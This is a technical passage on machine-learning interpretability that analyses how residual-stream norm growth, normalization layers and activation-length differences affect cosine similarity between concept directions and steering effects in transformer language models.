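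Suppose that all updates have the same covariance across inputs and are uncorrelated with one another. Layers 8 and 32 then have the first eight updates in common, and their CKA is 8/32, or 0.25. In general, the CKA between an earlier layer l and a later layer m is l/m. Its average over all pairs in a model with L layers is (L + 1)/(2L), so the effective depth is

2L/(L + 1)

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and it stays below 2 for any number of layers. A low effective depth therefore doesn't show that layers are inactive, since a model that added completely new content at every layer would also score below 2.

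The scores of trained models are mostly lower still. They fall short of the reference by 32% to 44% in the Qwen3.5 models, 40% to 41% in OLMo-2, 23% to 28% in Pythia, and 21% to 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To find out why, Gahtan and colleagues replaced the idealized updates with ones closer to each model's own. Using the real update sizes, with or without the initial stream, left all 16 models below the reference. Also using the measured similarity between updates put all 16 above it. The shortfall therefore comes mostly from correlation between updates, not their sizes.

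Correlated updates would make the norm grow faster than the square root of depth if they pointed in similar directions. But CKA is unaffected by rotation, so updates from two layers can have the same structure but point in quite different directions. The CKA result therefore rules out unrelated updates, but it doesn't show that real updates are aligned.

Models with random weights had effective depths in the same low range as trained ones, so most of the similarity between layers comes from the additive design rather than from training. Training lowered effective depth in the Qwen3.5 models but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.1 to 1.5.

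### Training experiments that change growth

Four modifications of the standard design change growth in different ways.

If every normalized update in a Peri-LN model adds the same variance, β, and the updates are uncorrelated with the stream, the variance at layer l is about its starting value plus lβ, so the norm grows as the square root of depth. Kim and colleagues trained pre-norm, post-norm and Peri-LN models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens each, using five random seeds. The variance in pre-norm models rose about linearly with depth before training and exponentially afterward. It stayed much more moderate in Peri-LN models.

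Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling to remedy the curse of depth. It multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l, so the 16th layer receives an input a quarter of the usual size and, all else being equal, adds a smaller update.

Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic network stores the direction of the stream as a vector of fixed length and its norm as a separate number. It removes the part of each update that points along the stream, then rescales the rest relative to the stream's current norm. Each update therefore turns the stream by a controlled angle, whatever the norm. The update at layer l starts at 1/√l of the stream's norm, though training can change this ratio. The starting ratios reproduce the square-root growth that comes from adding perpendicular updates of length 1.

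In contrast, Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE replaces each layer's separate gains with shared gains that it scales and rotates according to depth. It does this both where a layer reads from the residual stream and where it writes to it. Their models learned to shrink what later layers read and enlarge what those layers write. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the multiplier on the written updates grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last.

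| Change | Trained by | Model size | Growth compared with pre-norm | Result compared with pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri-LN | Kim and colleagues | 400M | lower | loss 3.34 against 3.43 |
| Peri-LN | Kim and colleagues | 1.5B | lower | loss 3.18 against 3.29 |
| Peri-LN | Kim and colleagues | 3.2B | lower | loss 3.11 against 3.20 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Srivastava and Kanan | 6.7B | not reported at this size; at 1.3B, final variance about 3.5 times lower | loss 2.464 against 2.545 |
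| Norm-agnostic network | Figliolia and Millidge | 900M, 18 to 40 layers | norm up to 120 times lower | lower loss at every depth |
| LayerRoPE | Srivastava and Kanan | 1.3B | final variance 4 times higher | loss 2.505 against 2.648 |

Models with weaker growth and models with stronger growth both reached a lower loss than their pre-norm counterparts. LayerRoPE also lowered the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter Peri-LN model from 2.584 to 2.511, while raising its final variance 94-fold. Growth is thus not harmful in itself, and a lower loss does not show whether concepts are organized differently in a flatter stream. Srivastava and Kanan conclude that layers need to match what they read and write to their depth, and that the size of the stream matters less.

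Models also learn to compensate for restrictions on growth. In Srivastava and Kanan's Peri-LN models, the output gains in later layers reached as much as three times the first layer's, so later layers still wrote larger updates. In a 24-layer model with LayerNorm Scaling, the prescribed multiplier falls to about 0.2 by the last layer. The learned gains undid most of this reduction, and the combined multiplier before attention never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value. Comparing flat and growing streams therefore requires measuring the norms after training, because the design alone does not guarantee a difference.

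LayerNorm Scaling also failed to make late layers more useful in a separate study. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and compared them on three diagnostics:

- a depth score, which measures how far into the model the layers still influence the processing of later tokens;
- the overlap between the five most likely next tokens at each layer and at the end of the model;
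- the accuracy on a simple reasoning task when the researchers read an answer from an intermediate layer.

None of the three showed a benefit. The models with LayerNorm Scaling had a lower depth score than the standard ones, their intermediate predictions resembled the final ones at an earlier layer, and their accuracy peaked at an earlier layer. At 1.7 billion parameters, the loss was 1.97 with scaling and 1.96 without it.

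Kapl and colleagues did get more use out of late layers by growing the model during training. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of middle layers until the model reached full depth. The accuracy of these models kept rising up to the last of their 24 layers, while the standard model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18. How a model uses its late layers therefore depends on its training history as well as on any limit its design places on the updates.

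### What matched models could settle

If norm growth causes orthogonalisation, otherwise matched models with flatter norms should show less of it. The cosine similarity between concept directions should fall less with depth in a Peri-LN or norm-agnostic model than in a pre-norm model trained on the same data, and more in a LayerRoPE model. A stricter comparison would use nGPT, which returns the stream to length 1 after every update and which Franke and colleagues trained alongside their own design. If concept directions separate just as much in nGPT, the separation does not require norm growth.

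These experiments leave the prediction open because they measured related quantities, not the cosine similarity between the directions for two concepts at the same layer. Kim and colleagues compared whole activations at different layers and found them most similar in trained pre-norm models. Kapl and colleagues measured how models use their depth. Srivastava and Kanan measured cosines between tokens, and Figliolia and Millidge measured how widely activations spread over different directions.

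In the most relevant of these measurements, Figliolia and Millidge normalized the activations and found that they spread over more directions in the late layers of the standard models. The number of directions stayed fairly stable in the norm-agnostic models, where the norm grew less. Unrelated concept directions tend to have lower cosines when they can vary over more dimensions. For example, if the effective number of dimensions rose from 100 to 400, the typical cosine between unrelated directions would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The late spread in the standard models could therefore lower the cosines between concept directions.

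Figliolia and Millidge attribute the spread to the way pre-norm layers handle tokens with different norms. The same update turns some tokens too far and others not far enough, and these errors may build up over many layers. They did not test this explanation separately. Their network also removes each update's mean and the part parallel to the residual stream, and adds a learned control on the update's size. Any of these changes could affect the spread.

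Srivastava and Kanan's result on tokens comes from looped models, which pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. In a 770-million-parameter model, the norm of the looping stream reached about 10⁹ with LayerRoPE and about 10³ without it. For most of training, the cosine similarity between different tokens was clearly lower with LayerRoPE. Without it, the average was between 0.96 and 0.99, even after the researchers subtracted the mean. Larger norms went with lower similarity, as the norm-growth explanation would predict, but LayerRoPE also changed what each layer read and wrote, and the vectors represented tokens rather than concepts.

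A proper test would record the norms and concept cosines at every layer, using the same texts for all the models and several training seeds for each design. If the cosines fell equally in all the models, norm growth would be an unlikely cause. If they fell more in designs that increase norm growth and less in designs that reduce it, growth or something that accompanies it would be a serious candidate. Even then, the comparison could not attribute the effect to the norm alone, because each design also changes the updates to the stream.

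## What a change in length can and cannot do to cosine similarity

Training matched models would show whether cosines fall more where norms grow more. Even without that experiment, we know that lengthening two vectors without changing their directions does not change the cosine between them. Adding new components to the vectors can lower the cosine, raise it or leave it unchanged, even for the same growth in length.

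### Scale invariance

Let a and b be two concept directions, and multiply them by positive numbers α and β. The dot product becomes αβ times as large, and so does the product of the norms:

cos(αa, βb) = αβ (a · b) / (α‖a‖ β‖b‖) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = cos(a, b)

The factors cancel even when they differ, so the cosine would stay the same if one direction grew tenfold while the other shrank by half. *Exploiting Distribution Constraints for Scalable and Efficient Image Retrieval* (2024) contains the same short proof and another showing that rotating both vectors together leaves their cosine unchanged.

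The same result applies to the activations from which the directions are computed. If a layer tripled every activation, the two class means and their difference would also triple, and the difference would still point the same way. This holds only if the factor is the same for every text. If activations grow more for texts with a concept than for texts without it, the difference between their means can change direction.

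*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) treats invariance to scaling and invariance to translation (adding the same vector to everything) as separate properties of a similarity measure. Cosine similarity is invariant to scaling but not to translation. For example, the toy directions (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) have a cosine of 0.48, but adding (10, 0, 0) to both raises it to 0.93. If a concept direction is a difference of mean activations, though, a vector added to every activation cancels out.

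Growth therefore cannot cause orthogonalisation if it only multiplies every activation by the same number or adds the same vector to all of them, however large. Some other change that accompanies the growth must lower the cosine. Besides separate additions and noisier averages, this could be unequal growth between texts, or learned gains that stretch some coordinates more than others.

Because cosine similarity is scale-invariant, increasing the norm of the residual stream does not by itself make more nearly perpendicular directions available. The number that fit in a space depends on its dimensions, and scaling vectors from length 1 to length 1,000 leaves the angles between them unchanged. In the comments on Heimersheim and Turner's *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (2023), a reader wondered whether models increase the norm so that layers can choose from a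 large number of such directions.

### Measures that depend on length

Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product and Euclidean distance change when vectors get longer. The directions (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) have a dot product of 12 and are 5.1 apart. Tripling both raises the dot product to 108 and the distance to 15.3, while the cosine stays at 0.48. Plotted by layer, growth like this would make the two concepts appear to become more alike by dot product but to move apart by distance.

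*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which describes a method for detecting harmful prompts, uses angles because Euclidean distance mixes a concept's direction with its intensity. Euclidean distance is also affected by the growth of a pre-norm stream's norm with depth.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) also uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product to compare how strongly texts express a feature. The average dot product between a feature and a set of activations depends on the activations' lengths. Suppose the activations from two sets of texts all have a cosine of 0.3 with a feature of length 1, but the activations have length 20 in one set and 10 in the other. The average dot products are 6 and 3, so the first set looks twice as relevant to the feature even though the average cosines are equal.

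Differences in length can also dominate the results of principal component analysis (PCA), which researchers often use to plot activations in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Suppose two texts with a concept have activations (10, 1) and (30, 1), and two texts without it have (10, −1) and (30, −1). The variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the first component accounts for 99% of the variance and almost entirely reflects length. If every activation is first scaled to length 1, the first component reflects the concept instead. The difference of means points along the second coordinate with or without this scaling.

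*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a real case of this in Gemma 3 4B. Lee recorded the residual stream at the last token of 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical examples, such as square circles and the sentence "This sentence is false". The first two principal components' combined share of the variance rose from 59.5% at layer 0 to 94.3% at layer 12, then fell to 74.4% by layer 18 and 52.4% by layer 33. A reader might conclude from these figures that the model squeezes its representations into a plane and then spreads them out again.

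At layer 12, however, the first component held 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with the norm was 0.99995. After Lee scaled every activation to length 1, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. The raw plot at that layer therefore mostly showed which prompts had long activations. Information about the concepts was still present, since a linear classifier separated coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12, where guessing would give 0.5. Lee checked the effect of length only at layer 12, so it is unclear how much of the change across the other layers also came from length.

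In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first component was similarly dominant in the middle layers of ten models, with 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They traced this to massive activations. Excluding the first token does not reliably fix the problem. It reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

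Delisle and Tan also showed how such dominance can hide errors. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned features, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the first component. Almost all of the total variance lay along one direction that was easy to rebuild, so the 99.96% figure mostly reflected how well the autoencoders rebuilt that direction. The first component was also much weaker at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B than in the middle. A measure that gives long vectors more weight can therefore change with depth just because massive activations appear or disappear.

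### Three outcomes from one norm curve

Cosine similarity avoids these problems, but additions to the vectors still affect it. If two concept directions start with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and each grows by 4.5% per layer for 30 layers, each ends up with a length of 1.045³⁰, or about 3.75, and a squared length of about 14.03. Heimersheim and Turner measured this growth rate for the residual stream of GPT2-XL, though a concept direction may grow faster or slower.

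If the layers only stretch the two directions, the dot product grows from 0.6 to 8.42 and the cosine stays at 0.6.

Now suppose the layers add a component p to the first direction and a component q to the second. Let p and q be perpendicular to each other and to both original directions. Each needs a length of about 3.61 to bring the total to 3.75. Most of the terms in the new dot product are then zero:

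(a + p) · (b + q) = a · b + a · q + p · b + p · q = 0.6

The dot product is still 0.6, but the product of the norms has risen from 1 to 14.03, so the cosine is now 0.6/14.03, or about 0.04.

Finally, suppose the layers add one component c to both directions, again perpendicular to a and b and again of length 3.61. It contributes its full squared length to the dot product:

(a + c) · (b + c) = a · b + ‖c‖² = 0.6 + 13.03 = 13.63

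The cosine is 13.63/14.03, or about 0.97. If the growth is spread evenly over the layers, the three cases develop as follows:

| Layers of growth | Length of each direction | Cosine, stretching only | Cosine, separate additions | Cosine, one common addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 2.41 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 3.75 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

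The length column is the same in every case, so a researcher who saw only the norms could not tell whether the concept directions had become nearly perpendicular or nearly identical.

In activation space, an addition to a concept direction is the layers' average output for texts with the concept minus their average output for texts without it. For anger and sadness, a common addition might come from layers that help produce a sympathetic reply to any unhappy message. Separate additions might come from layers that make words about conflict more likely for anger and words about loss more likely for sadness. Real layers could easily make both kinds of addition at once.

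One formula covers the mixtures. If both directions grow by a factor g, and the additions p and q are perpendicular to the original directions, then

new cosine = (1/g²) cos(a, b) + (1 − 1/g²) cos(p, q)

The new cosine is a weighted average of the old cosine and the cosine between the additions. Growth shifts the weight toward the additions, but it doesn't determine the cosine between them. For g = 3.75, the weights are 7% for the old cosine and 93% for the cosine between the additions. If the old cosine is 0.6 and the additions also have a cosine of 0.6, the new cosine stays at 0.6, even though both directions have turned a long way. If the additions instead have a cosine of −0.2, the new cosine is −0.14.

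By the same formula, the norm-growth explanation predicts a steep fall in cosine similarity. Residual-stream norms in released models grew by factors ranging from 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B to 8.8 in a Llama model. If concept directions grew as much as these streams, entirely through separate additions, a cosine of 0.6 would fall to 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B and to less than 0.01 in the Llama model, which is below the typical cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A substantial cosine late in a fast-growing model would mean that the additions have something in common, that much of the growth is stretching, or that the concept directions grow less than the stream.

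Some stretching is likely, since the updates in GPT2-XL were too short to produce the observed growth unless they partly reinforced what was already in the stream. Suppose that, over the 30 layers, stretching of the concept directions and separate additions each contributed a factor of 1.94 to the growth. The cosine would then fall from 0.6 to 0.16 rather than to 0.04. But the layers may reinforce the stream without reinforcing a concept direction, for example by strengthening something that all texts have in common, which cancels in the difference of means.

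Raw dot products help distinguish the cases because stretching raises them 14-fold, while separate additions leave them unchanged. If the layers removed the component that the two directions share without replacing it, the dot product would fall. The test is incomplete because the layers could remove most of the overlap and stretch what was left until the dot product returned to 0.6. To rule that out, researchers would also have to check whether the later directions still contain the original ones.

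### The fixed-dot-product argument

Separate additions lower the cosine because they leave its numerator, the dot product, unchanged while increasing its denominator, the product of the two lengths. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument of this form to explain why language models represent different concepts in nearly perpendicular directions.

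They study a simplified model in which both a text and its next word reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" makes clear that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so "king" and "queen" are both possible. The model assigns a vector to each text and each possible next word. Their dot product determines the word's probability, as in the last step of a transformer.

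Each concept then has two difference vectors. For gender, one is the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen". The other is the difference between the vectors of two texts that establish opposite genders.

When a text makes the gender clear, the wrong word should have a probability close to zero. The ratio between two words' probabilities is the exponential of a dot product, so a ratio close to zero requires a dot product far from zero. Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound for the dot product between a concept's two difference vectors. If the correct word has a probability of 0.5 and every learned probability is within 0.001 of its true value, the dot product must exceed 12.4. If they are all within 0.0001, it must exceed 17.0.

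For two different concepts, the training data fix the dot product between their difference vectors at a moderate value, regardless of the vectors' lengths. If establishing that the second concept holds triples the odds of the first, the dot product is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the second concept has no bearing on the first, the dot product is zero.

Suppose that each concept's two difference vectors are equal and that all concepts have vectors of the same length. At the smallest lengths the bound allows, the cosine between the two related concepts is 1.1/12.4, or about 0.09, with the larger error and 1.1/17.0, or about 0.06, with the smaller one. The relation between the concepts in the data is the same in both cases. The cosine is lower with the smaller error only because the model is more certain about each concept separately, which requires longer vectors.

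Jiang and colleagues support parts of this argument. They prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, a concept's two vectors grow without limit and become aligned. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between word differences for the same concept was 0.97 or higher. Differences for separate concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts depended on each other in the data. Word vectors from LLaMA-2 showed a weaker form of this pattern, with some alignment within a concept and almost none between concepts.

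They offer the step from large norms to small cosines as a plausible rationale, not a theorem. This rationale also concerns norm growth during training, in the space where the model chooses its next word, whereas norm growth with depth happens within a single forward pass of a trained model. In the middle layers, the training data do not determine the dot product between two concept directions, so it could rise or fall as the directions get longer.

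Because of the final normalization, a longer stream does not by itself produce larger dot products with the word vectors at the output. Larger dot products have to come from the stream's direction, the gains or the output matrix. The argument therefore explains how fixed dot products and growing norms can produce nearly perpendicular concepts, but it is not evidence that growth across layers has this effect.

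### By-product or real separation

Even if separate additions caused a measured fall in cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.04, it would be unclear whether to call the fall a by-product of norm growth.

There is a good case for calling the drop in cosine similarity an artifact. The original directions a and b are still present at their original lengths, so the layers have not removed anything that the two concepts share. Almost any large additions that differed between the two concepts would have lowered the cosine, even if they had nothing to do with the concepts' meanings. If the examples of anger happen to contain more exclamation marks and the examples of sadness more past-tense verbs, layers that add information about punctuation and tense would make the two directions look more distinct.

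*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes the general risk that a difference of means can absorb high-variance structure unrelated to the target concept. To reduce this risk when computing a direction for pain in 25 models, the study removed the principal components that together explained half of the variance in its control sentences.

There is also a good case for calling it a real separation. The new directions are almost at right angles, and because of normalization, later layers respond to the stream's direction. Pushing an activation 10 units along the first new direction would change a monitor's reading along the second by only 0.4, compared with 6 before the additions. Addition may also be the practical way for a model to separate two concepts, if Heimersheim and Turner are right that old features are easier to overshadow than to delete. On that view, the model reorganizes its concepts by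 diluting the shared component, and the growth in length is a consequence.

Concept directions turn with depth in released models, and a change in length alone cannot cause this. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that most of the turning happens in the layers where a concept forms, and that the direction then becomes fairly stable. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of those layers is 0.285. This is close to the worked example, where a direction of length 1 that grows to 3.75 through perpendicular additions has a cosine of 1/3.75, or 0.27, with the original direction.

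However, adding the same vector to both concept directions turns each one by exactly as much as adding separate vectors does, and it raises the cosine between them to 0.97. Rotating the whole space could also turn both directions while leaving the cosine between them at 0.6. The observed turning shows that layers do more than stretch concept directions, but not that they separate them.

The disagreement comes down to which components later layers use. Suppose again that someone pushes the stream 10 units along the first new direction. In a layer that still reads the original directions, the input would change by 2.7 along a and 1.6 along b. The second change is 60% of the first, as it was before the additions, so the concepts are still just as entangled for that layer. For a layer that reads the new directions in full, they would be almost independent.

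The cosine is the same in both situations, so only an intervention on the model can distinguish them. Without one, a falling cosine is evidence that the directions have separated, but not that the model has learned to use the concepts separately.

### Unequal lengths

The cosine between two concept directions can also fall because they lose a shared component that came from length. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference of means approximately isolates a concept only if everything else in the activations has a similar average in both sets of texts. A difference in activation length between the sets breaks this assumption, because activations usually have a large average that points in roughly the same direction for all texts.

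Suppose that texts with neither of two concepts have a mean activation of (10, 0, 0). Each concept adds a signal of length 1 in its own direction, and the two signals are perpendicular. Texts with either concept also have activations about 10% longer, so their means are (11, 1, 0) and (11, 0, 1). Subtracting the baseline gives concept directions of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1):

cos = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

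The two signals are perpendicular, so the whole cosine comes from the extra length. If the difference in length disappears in later layers, the directions become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the cosine falls to zero. A plot of the cosine by depth would then look as if the model were separating two related concepts, although the signals were perpendicular from the start.

The effect depends on the size of the length gap relative to the signals. If the mean activation has length 10 and the signals have length 1, a gap of 10% gives a cosine of 0.5, a gap of 5% gives 0.2, and a gap of 2% gives 0.04. If texts with one concept are 10% longer than the baseline and texts with the other are 10% shorter, the cosine is −0.5, and removing both differences would raise it to zero.

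Norm growth does not necessarily close the gap. If every activation grows 3.75-fold, the gap remains 10%, the signals grow in proportion, and the cosine stays at 0.5. If the stream grows by the same factor but the signals stay at length 1, a constant 10% gap would produce a shared component of length 3.75 and raise the cosine to 0.93. Unrelated concepts can therefore look increasingly similar as the stream grows if their signals do not grow with it.

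Growth could have the opposite effect if the layers add about the same amount to long and short activations. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a pre-norm layer can match its updates to the stream's norm only on average across tokens. Suppose the mean activations for the two concepts start at a length of about 11, and the baseline mean at 10. If the layers then lengthen all three by the same absolute amount, the shared component, which is unrelated to either concept's meaning, keeps its length of 1. If the two perpendicular signals meanwhile grow to 3.75, the directions become (1, 3.75, 0) and (1, 0, 3.75), with a cosine of 0.07. The dot product is still 1, so this is another case of a fixed numerator and a growing denominator.

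Residual-stream vectors from real sets of texts sometimes differ in average length by several percent, and the difference varies with depth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked LLaMA-3-8B more than 12,000 factual questions and measured the norm of the residual stream at the tokens that name each question's subject. For wrong answers that did not draw on anything the model associated with the subject, the average norm fell to about 95% of the norm for correct answers in layers 10 to 15 and was closer to equal in other layers. For wrong answers that did draw on such associations, the norms were close to those for correct answers in all layers.

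Cheang and colleagues attribute the gap to how often the subjects appear in the training data, because earlier work had found larger norms for more common names. They used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Wrong answers without a learned association made up 94% of responses about the least-viewed subjects and 34% of responses about the most-viewed ones.

A concept direction for "the model recalls a fact" computed from these tokens would therefore contain a component for length, as would a direction for any other concept whose examples differed in how famous their subjects were. This shared component would make the two directions look somewhat related in the middle layers and less so later, as the gap in length narrowed. If the mean has length 10 and the signals have length 1, as before, a 5% gap would account for a cosine of 0.2.

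For some common concepts, the gap is probably small. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models, using four datasets. Classifiers given only the norm of each activation performed close to chance, while those given activations scaled to norm 1 did almost as well as those given raw activations. The norm therefore carried little information about these concepts on individual texts.

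This limits the average gap more tightly when the norms vary less. For TruthfulQA questions, the standard deviation of the norm was 6% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51% in Gemma-2-9B. If the norms in each class followed a bell curve, a 10% gap between the classes would let a norm-only classifier reach about 80% accuracy in Llama but only about 54% in Gemma. The near-chance results therefore make a 10% gap very unlikely in Llama but leave it possible in Gemma, where a difference of means would include all of it.

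Aparin and Gaintseva also found that the norms of different texts were most uniform after the last layer in all seven models. If a set of texts does have longer activations, the difference in length may well shrink near the last layer, and that shrinking would look like late separation of concepts.

Scaling every activation to length 1 before averaging removes most of the effect, reducing the cosine from 0.5 to 0.002 in the worked example. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* describes rescaling together with subtracting a common mean as a standard correction for activations that all point in similar directions. Subtracting the same vector from every activation does not change a difference of means, so in that case the correction comes from the rescaling.

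*The Pain Axis* removes the largest principal components, which could also help. This would remove the length component wherever length dominates the variance, as it did in Lee's prompts. It's a less precise correction, though, because it also removes any part of a concept that lies along those components. If two concepts really do share that part, the cosine between them will fall.

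## How normalization layers change angles and the effect of a direction

Researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between concept directions in the raw residual stream, but every layer of a pre-norm model takes a normalized copy of the stream as input. Normalization can change the angle between two directions. It also weakens the effect of a direction of fixed length as the stream's norm grows, even when no angle changes.

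### The steps of a normalization layer

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that LayerNorm's first step, subtracting the mean, removes the part of a vector along the uniform vector (1, 1, ..., 1). LayerNorm then scales the result to length √d, multiplies it by the gain and adds the shift. RMSNorm only scales the vector and multiplies it by the gain.

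Subtracting the mean can greatly change the angle between two vectors. The vectors (11, 10, 9) and (10, 11, 9) have a cosine similarity of 0.997. After mean subtraction they become (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Scaling two vectors to length √d doesn't change the angle between them. But scaling activations before averaging them can change a concept direction computed from their average, because short activations then get more weight than they would unscaled.

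The gain can change angles because it stretches some coordinates more than others. A gain of (3, 1) turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1):

cos = (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

A gain can also lower a cosine. Applying a gain of (1/3, 1) to the new vectors would make them perpendicular again. The effect also depends on the vectors, since a gain of (3, 1) leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) perpendicular. According to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026), the normalized vectors stay on a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. Otherwise the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and changes some angles. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes how the gain in LayerNorm can also tilt the subspace left by mean subtraction.

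Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models. They calculated the average angle between the residual stream and the uniform vector, and the average angle by which normalization turned the stream.

| Model | Normalization | Stream and uniform vector | Turn before attention | Turn before MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.5° | 30.5° | 32.7° |
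| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.6° | 49.1° | 52.8° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.9° | 12.4° | 21.7° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.7° | 19.6° | – |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.3° | 11.0° | 28.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° | 17.1° | 23.5° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° | 19.6° | 24.6° |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, the stream is almost perpendicular to the uniform vector, so subtracting the mean would remove very little. In GPT-2 XL, it removes about 4% of the squared length and turns the stream by about 11 degrees. The Llama models have no mean subtraction or shift, so their turns of 17 to 25 degrees come entirely from the gains.

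A normalization layer's gains can turn each vector by 20 degrees but change the angle between two concept directions much less. If the stream's coordinates were all about the same size, a 20-degree turn would require gains with a standard deviation of about 36% of their mean. If those gains also followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the concepts, the typical cosine between unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would rise only from 0.016 to 0.019. The angle would change a lot only if the concept directions depended heavily on coordinates with unusual gains.

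Gains also change with depth, which could change cosines from layer to layer if the gains of different coordinates change by different factors. Srivastava and Kanan found that almost all the gains before the MLPs in LLaMA-2 7B follow one shared curve, and scaling every coordinate by the same factor leaves cosines unchanged.

### The effect of a small change in the stream

Suppose someone adds a small vector v to a stream x. Let x̂ be the stream scaled to length 1. The part of v along x̂ changes the stream's length by about v · x̂, while the perpendicular part barely changes it. The new direction of the stream is therefore about

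(x + v) / (‖x‖ + v · x̂)

Subtracting the old direction, x̂, and dropping terms that contain v twice leaves (v − (v · x̂) x̂) / ‖x‖. RMSNorm also multiplies by √d and the gain, so its output changes by about

g ⊙ (√d / ‖x‖) (v − (v · x̂) x̂)

RMSNorm removes the component of v parallel to the residual stream x, multiplies the rest by √d/‖x‖, and applies the gain. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean from both x and v.

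For example, let x be (10, 0, 0, 0), v be (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) and every gain be 1. The 0.3 lies along the stream, so normalization removes it. The 0.4 is scaled by √d/‖x‖, which is 2/10, and becomes about 0.08. The exact change in the second coordinate is 0.078.

As the stream's norm grows, the normalization factor √d/‖x‖ shrinks. A perpendicular vector of length 5 turns a stream of length 100 by about 2.9 degrees. After 30 layers of 5% growth, the stream has length 432, and the same vector turns it by only about 0.7 degrees. A concept vector keeps its original effect if it grows as fast as the stream, which in this example means reaching a length of about 21.6.

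The factor is the same for every direction added to a given stream, so it cannot change the cosine between two of them. If two directions have a cosine of 0.48, pushing the stream along the first moves it 48% as far along the second, but both movements are smaller in a longer stream. An experimenter who adds a steering vector of the same length at every layer could therefore find fewer side effects in late layers and wrongly conclude that concepts are better separated there. The intended effect would also shrink, so the ratio of the side effect to the intended effect is more informative than the side effect alone.

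Removing the parts of two directions that lie along the stream can change their cosine, but the change depends on the stream's direction, not its length. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.16 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the stream. After normalization, and before the gain, their cosine is (0.16 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.08. Normalization also removes most of any shared component that comes from unequal activation lengths, so a change in the size of that component in the raw stream would have little effect on what the model computes.

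A vector's effect depends on the length of the stream, so the vector's raw length is a poor measure of steering strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses steering vectors whose length is a fixed fraction of the stream's norm, so that results from models of different sizes are comparable. Scaling vectors this way also helps when comparing layers.

Adding the same vector also turns the streams of different tokens in a layer by different angles. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that the angle depends on the token's initial norm and its alignment with the vector. With the 53% variation in norm they measured in Gemma-2-9B, a perpendicular vector a fifth as long as the average stream would turn a token one standard deviation above the average norm by 7 degrees and a token one standard deviation below it by 23 degrees. With 8% variation, typical of their Llama and Qwen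 models, the angles would be about 10 and 12 degrees.

### The effective layer horizon

The 5% growth example comes from Turner, who suggested that late layers might depend mainly on the outputs of recent layers because growth dilutes older ones. He defined the effective layer horizon as the smallest k for which the model works about as well when each layer receives only the outputs of the previous k layers.

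Joseph Miller tested this by removing older outputs from each layer's input and measuring the loss. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have an effective horizon. In GPT-2 XL, the loss was nearly 9 with the shortest horizons and fell smoothly toward its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon lengthened. It fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25 layers.

The curve probably overstates how quickly old outputs lose importance. With a horizon of 25, the first 25 layers still receive their usual input, so lengthening the horizon affects only the later layers. Turner proposed enforcing horizons of up to 20 layers only on layers after the 20th, which would avoid this problem but leave out the early layers. Removing old outputs also reduces the stream's norm, and normalization then enlarges what remains. Some of the extra loss may come from these unusual inputs rather than from the missing information.

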